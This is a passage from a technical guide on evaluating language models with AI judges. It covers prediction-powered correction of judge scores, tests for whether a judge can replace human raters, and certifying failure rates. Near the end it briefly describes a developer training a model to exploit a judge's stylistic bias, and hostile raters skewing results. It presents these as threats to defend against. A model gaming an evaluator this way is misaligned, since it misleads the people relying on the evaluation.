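A judge can also agree with people's preferences and still be bad at recognising correct answers. On MT-Bench, which records preferences, Norman and colleagues found similar kappas for Llama 3.3 70B (0.47) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.49). On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness, Llama's kappa was 0.28 and Claude's was 0.88. They recommend testing every judge on both kinds of data.

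Even that is only a first check, because the evaluator's own task may not resemble either benchmark. A law firm that wants an AI judge for contract summaries should compare the judge's verdicts with those of several lawyers on real summaries. It should also compare each lawyer in turn with the others, to see how well a person would do by the same measure. A high correlation with Arena would be very little evidence of how well the judge assesses contract summaries.

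## Combining a few human judgements with many automatic ones

An evaluator can use an AI judge without assuming its scores are accurate. The judge scores every item cheaply, people score a random sample of the same items, and the differences between the two sets of scores on that sample show how far off the judge is on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference.

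### Correcting the judge's average

To estimate how often raters would prefer model A to model B, an evaluator can:

1. Have the AI judge compare the two models' answers to every prompt.
2. Pick a random sample of the prompts and have people judge those answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. On the sample, subtract the judge's average from the human average.
4. Add this difference to the judge's average on the remaining prompts.

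In symbols:

estimate = J(rest) + [H(sample) − J(sample)]

Suppose the automatic judge prefers A on 60% of the prompts that people did not rate. On the sample that people did rate, the judge prefers A 58% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The estimated human preference for A is then 60 + (52 − 58) = 54%.

If the judge favours A by 6 points on average, both J(rest) and J(sample) will be about 6 points too high, and the error cancels. The evaluator doesn't need to know what causes the bias. But the sample has to be random, because if people judge only the prompts they find interesting, the judge's error on those may differ from its error on the rest.

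Without the correction, many AI verdicts can give a precise but wrong answer. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on six machine-translation datasets. For one AI judge, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

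### What the judge's verdicts are worth

Suppose people judge 500 comparisons and the AI judges those and 5,000 more. Raters choose each model half the time, and the judge agrees with them on 80% of comparisons, with errors equally common in both directions. A single human vote has a variance of 0.25. The difference between a human vote and the judge's verdict is 1 or −1 on 20% of comparisons and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20. The variance of the estimate is

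0.25/5,000 + 0.20/500 = 0.00045

Matching this precision with human votes alone would take 0.25/0.00045, or about 556 votes. The 5,000 extra verdicts therefore add as much precision as about 56 more human votes.

A tuned version gets more out of them by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = H(sample) + w × [J(rest) − J(sample)]

With w = 1, this is the plain method. The judge's bias still cancels for any fixed w, so the evaluator can choose the weight that gives the smallest variance, which here is about 0.55. The 500 human votes are then worth

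500/(1 − ρ² × 5,000/5,500)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human votes. In this balanced example, 80% agreement means a correlation of 0.6, and the result is about 743 votes.

| Judge's agreement with people | Plain method | Tuned method | Tuned, with unlimited AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 385 | 585 | 595 |
| 80% | 556 | 743 | 781 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,196 | 1,389 |
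| 95% | 1,667 | 1,897 | 2,632 |

A mediocre AI judge does little to reduce the number of human votes needed. At 70% agreement, roughly what Soumik's best judges reached on MT-Bench, the plain method does worse than using the human votes alone, and the tuned method adds the equivalent of only 85 human votes. Collecting more AI verdicts barely helps, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

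Whether the savings matter depends on the price of a human vote. At 80% agreement, the tuned method adds the equivalent of 243 human votes. Buying those votes would cost about $180 from crowdworkers or $1,700 from the translators in the earlier budget. The AI verdicts might cost as little as $6, though the evaluator also needs 5,000 more prompts and two answers to each.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning. With plenty of AI verdicts, the number of human labels needed falls by a share of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the AI verdicts and the human labels. A correlation of 0.6 cuts the number by about 36%. For example, detecting a 55% preference takes about 780 independent human votes without an AI judge, and about 530 with 5,000 further verdicts from a judge that agrees with humans 80% of the time.

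### Why high agreement may save little

When one outcome is much more common than the other, a judge's agreement with human checkers is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. Suppose a model answers 90% of factual questions correctly, and an automatic judge accepts 95% of the correct answers but rejects only half of the wrong ones. The judge agrees with human checkers 90.5% of the time, but its correlation with them is only 0.46, so it saves about 21% of the human labels. In the balanced example, a judge with 90% agreement saved up to 64%.

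Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for evaluating new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, an unbiased correction of this kind can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many AI verdicts the evaluator collects. The 90% judge in the table exceeds that limit because it is right 90% of the time, while the model it judges wins only half its comparisons.

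In their experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave probabilities instead, the gain was also slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was only a little less accurate than the judge. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain always stayed below two. The limit also doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. It does apply when the judges are people. An evaluator can use crowdworkers as the cheap judge and experts for the sample, but the crowd's votes help little if they are right less often than the model.

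### Getting more from the human sample

Both models should answer the same prompts. When Gao and colleagues compared systems on different inputs instead, the variance of the corrected estimate rose by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. In pairwise votes, both models answer the same prompt by design, but separate ratings may use different prompts for each model.

Ignoring the judge where it is uninformative can also help. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using only the verdicts that point in the right direction can reduce the variance further. The evaluator has to learn which verdicts these are from the human labels, which is hard with a small sample.

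Another problem with small samples is that the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the tuned method can then do worse than human labels alone, unless the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels. Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test can also give too many false positives with few labels, and proposed a permutation test as a safer alternative.

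Most versions of the method assume that earlier votes don't affect which models are compared next. If a site like Arena does use earlier votes to choose comparisons, the method needs a further adjustment. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to this case.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

The correction needs new human labels for each model, because an automatic judge may overrate one model and underrate another. An evaluator who wants to stop collecting human labels should first check that the judge does about as well as the raters it would replace.

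Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
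3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts, who cost more to hire.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The allowance means that a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than an expert. A hospital might reasonably choose a smaller one.

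On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed, though sometimes only after the researchers added examples to the prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset that compares chatbot conversations. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so current ones may do better.

That test requires the same raters to have judged many of the same items, but crowdworkers often judge only a few each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a version that needs only three or more human labels per item, from any raters. A computer draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It measures agreement before and after the swap, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The judge passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95%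 of the repetitions. For example, if agreement among the human labels is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall to about 0.34.

About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%, which is probably optimistic for an evaluator who must choose a prompt in advance. One image dataset also had known correct labels. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

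Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even a judge that answers at random can pass. This rules out much of the data on everyday chat. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, and also among the four careful students in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

Passing the test justifies replacing one of the three raters with the judge, but not all three, because copies of the same judge would make errors that don't average out. A judge can also pass by following the largest group of raters and ignoring a smaller one, so Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately when its views matter.

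### Certifying a model with an uncertain judge

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, published a method for this in January 2026. People label a small set of answers, which shows how often the judge flags bad answers (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it wrongly flags good ones (its false positive rate, FPR). If the real failure rate were exactly at the limit, the judge would flag

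FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit

of all answers. The evaluator lowers this figure by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty about the two rates, and certifies the model if the judge flags fewer answers than that.

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 10% and the model's true rate is 6%. People label 500 answers, of which 30 are bad, and an automatic judge scores another 5,000. The judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the model failed exactly 10% of the time, the judge would flag 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 10.8% of answers. Keeping the risk of false certification to 5% requires a margin of about 1.5 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 9.3%. At the true failure rate of 6%, the judge should flag about 7.3%.

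| Method | Chance of certifying this model |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 95% |
| With a judge that wrongly flags 2% of good answers | 99% |
| With a judge that wrongly flags 5% of good answers | 90% |

Using the last judge this way is worse than ignoring it, even though it looks accurate. Good answers are so common that a few false alarms among them add more uncertainty than the extra 5,000 verdicts remove.

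Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods were usually more likely than their own method to certify a good model, but theirs shows which kind of error the judge makes. This helps an evaluator choose or improve a judge. They describe the limit on false certification as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. The approximation may be poor when failures are very rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, 500 human labels will often contain no failures, and the evaluator can't estimate how many the judge would catch.

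The evaluator should also choose the judge using different data from the data used to estimate its error rates. Trying ten judges on the same 500 answers and keeping the one with the fewest errors would make its error rates seem lower than they are.

### What the correction can't repair

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. If the judge prefers long answers and people don't, the human-labelled sample will show the bias and the correction will remove it, but a preference that people share will stay in the estimate. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which adjusts judges to match human preferences, acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations of the human labels. Feng and colleagues say the same of their certificates.

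False human labels also bias the corrected estimate by their full amount, because the tuned formula always gives H(sample) full weight, whatever weight the judge gets. Suppose two models are equally good and 5% of the 500 human labels, or 25, come from hostile raters who always choose A. Honest raters would have chosen A about half the time, so the false labels raise A's share from 50% to 52.5%. The corrected estimate rises by the same 2.5 points, which gives A a false lead of about 17 Elo points. If the hostile raters instead reversed 25 honest votes for B, the estimate would rise by 5 points.

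Collecting more AI verdicts doesn't reduce this error. It makes the interval around the wrong answer narrower, so the evaluator becomes more likely to report a real preference for A:

| Evidence | Chance of wrongly finding A better, honest labels | With 25 hostile labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 2.5% | 20% |
| With a judge that agrees 80% of the time | 2.5% | 27% |
| With a judge that agrees 90% of the time | 2.5% | 37% |

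Replacing a large human evaluation with a small one also lets an attacker change the result with fewer false labels. The same 25 false labels would move the result by only a quarter of a point in a set of 5,000 human labels. An evaluator who uses this method should spend some of the savings on identity checks and gold questions for the remaining raters.

An attack on the judge is less dangerous. If a developer trains a model to write in a style that the judge overrates, the human sample will show that the judge's scores are too high, unless the style also fools people. The judge's scores become less useful, but the estimate stays unbiased.

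### Choosing a method for four common tasks

The right method depends first on whether a program can check the result, then on whether a correct answer exists, and finally on who can recognise a good answer. The numbers below apply to independent labels, so an evaluator with few raters needs more labels.

| Task | Who or what should judge | Human labels | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable code | Private automatic tests | About 60 tasks audited by engineers | Training on the tests or tuning to them |
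| Factual answers | AI judge with access to sources, corrected by human fact-checkers | About 500 | Convincing wrong answers |
| Expert advice | Experts, with a corrected AI judge if it agrees with them often enough | About 200 for a 60% preference, 780 for 55% | Raters without the expertise they claim |
| Everyday chat | People like the intended users | About 780 for a 55% preference, 4,900 for 52% | Style in a paid evaluation, false votes in a public one |

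For code, people should check the tests rather than vote on the answers. If engineers examine 60 randomly chosen tasks and find no faulty tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of tasks have faulty tests. If they find several, as OpenAI did in SWE-Bench Pro, they need to review the rest. Votes are still useful for qualities that tests miss, such as whether another programmer can read the code.

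**Factual questions** with short, fixed answers need only a program and an answer key. For longer answers, if a model is right 90% of the time, 500 human checks can measure its accuracy to within about 2.6 percentage points. Adding an automatic judge like the one that caught half the errors would narrow that only to 2.4. The human checkers need sources and enough time to use them, because a persuasive wrong answer can fool both them and the judge. The correction can't remove an error they share.

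When the task is to give **expert advice**, each human label is expensive, so even a modest saving can be worthwhile. A first review in *GDPval* cost $86, and at that price, cutting 780 comparisons to 530 would save about $21,500. But this requires 80% agreement and 5,000 further comparisons for the judge, and few evaluators have that many realistic professional tasks. The same experts may also be unavailable for the next round. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of advice on executive decisions, notes that once the original experts have left, adding newer models is infeasible without repeating the whole study. Including an old model in each new round would at least show whether the new experts judge differently.

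An AI judge helps least in evaluating everyday chat. With 70% agreement and 5,000 extra verdicts, it would cut the votes needed from 780 to about 670, saving roughly $80 at crowdworker rates. It is simpler to pay for all 780 votes, limit how many each person casts, and report the result with and without style control. A public site can collect far more votes, but it should check how few of them decide the ranking before announcing a winner.
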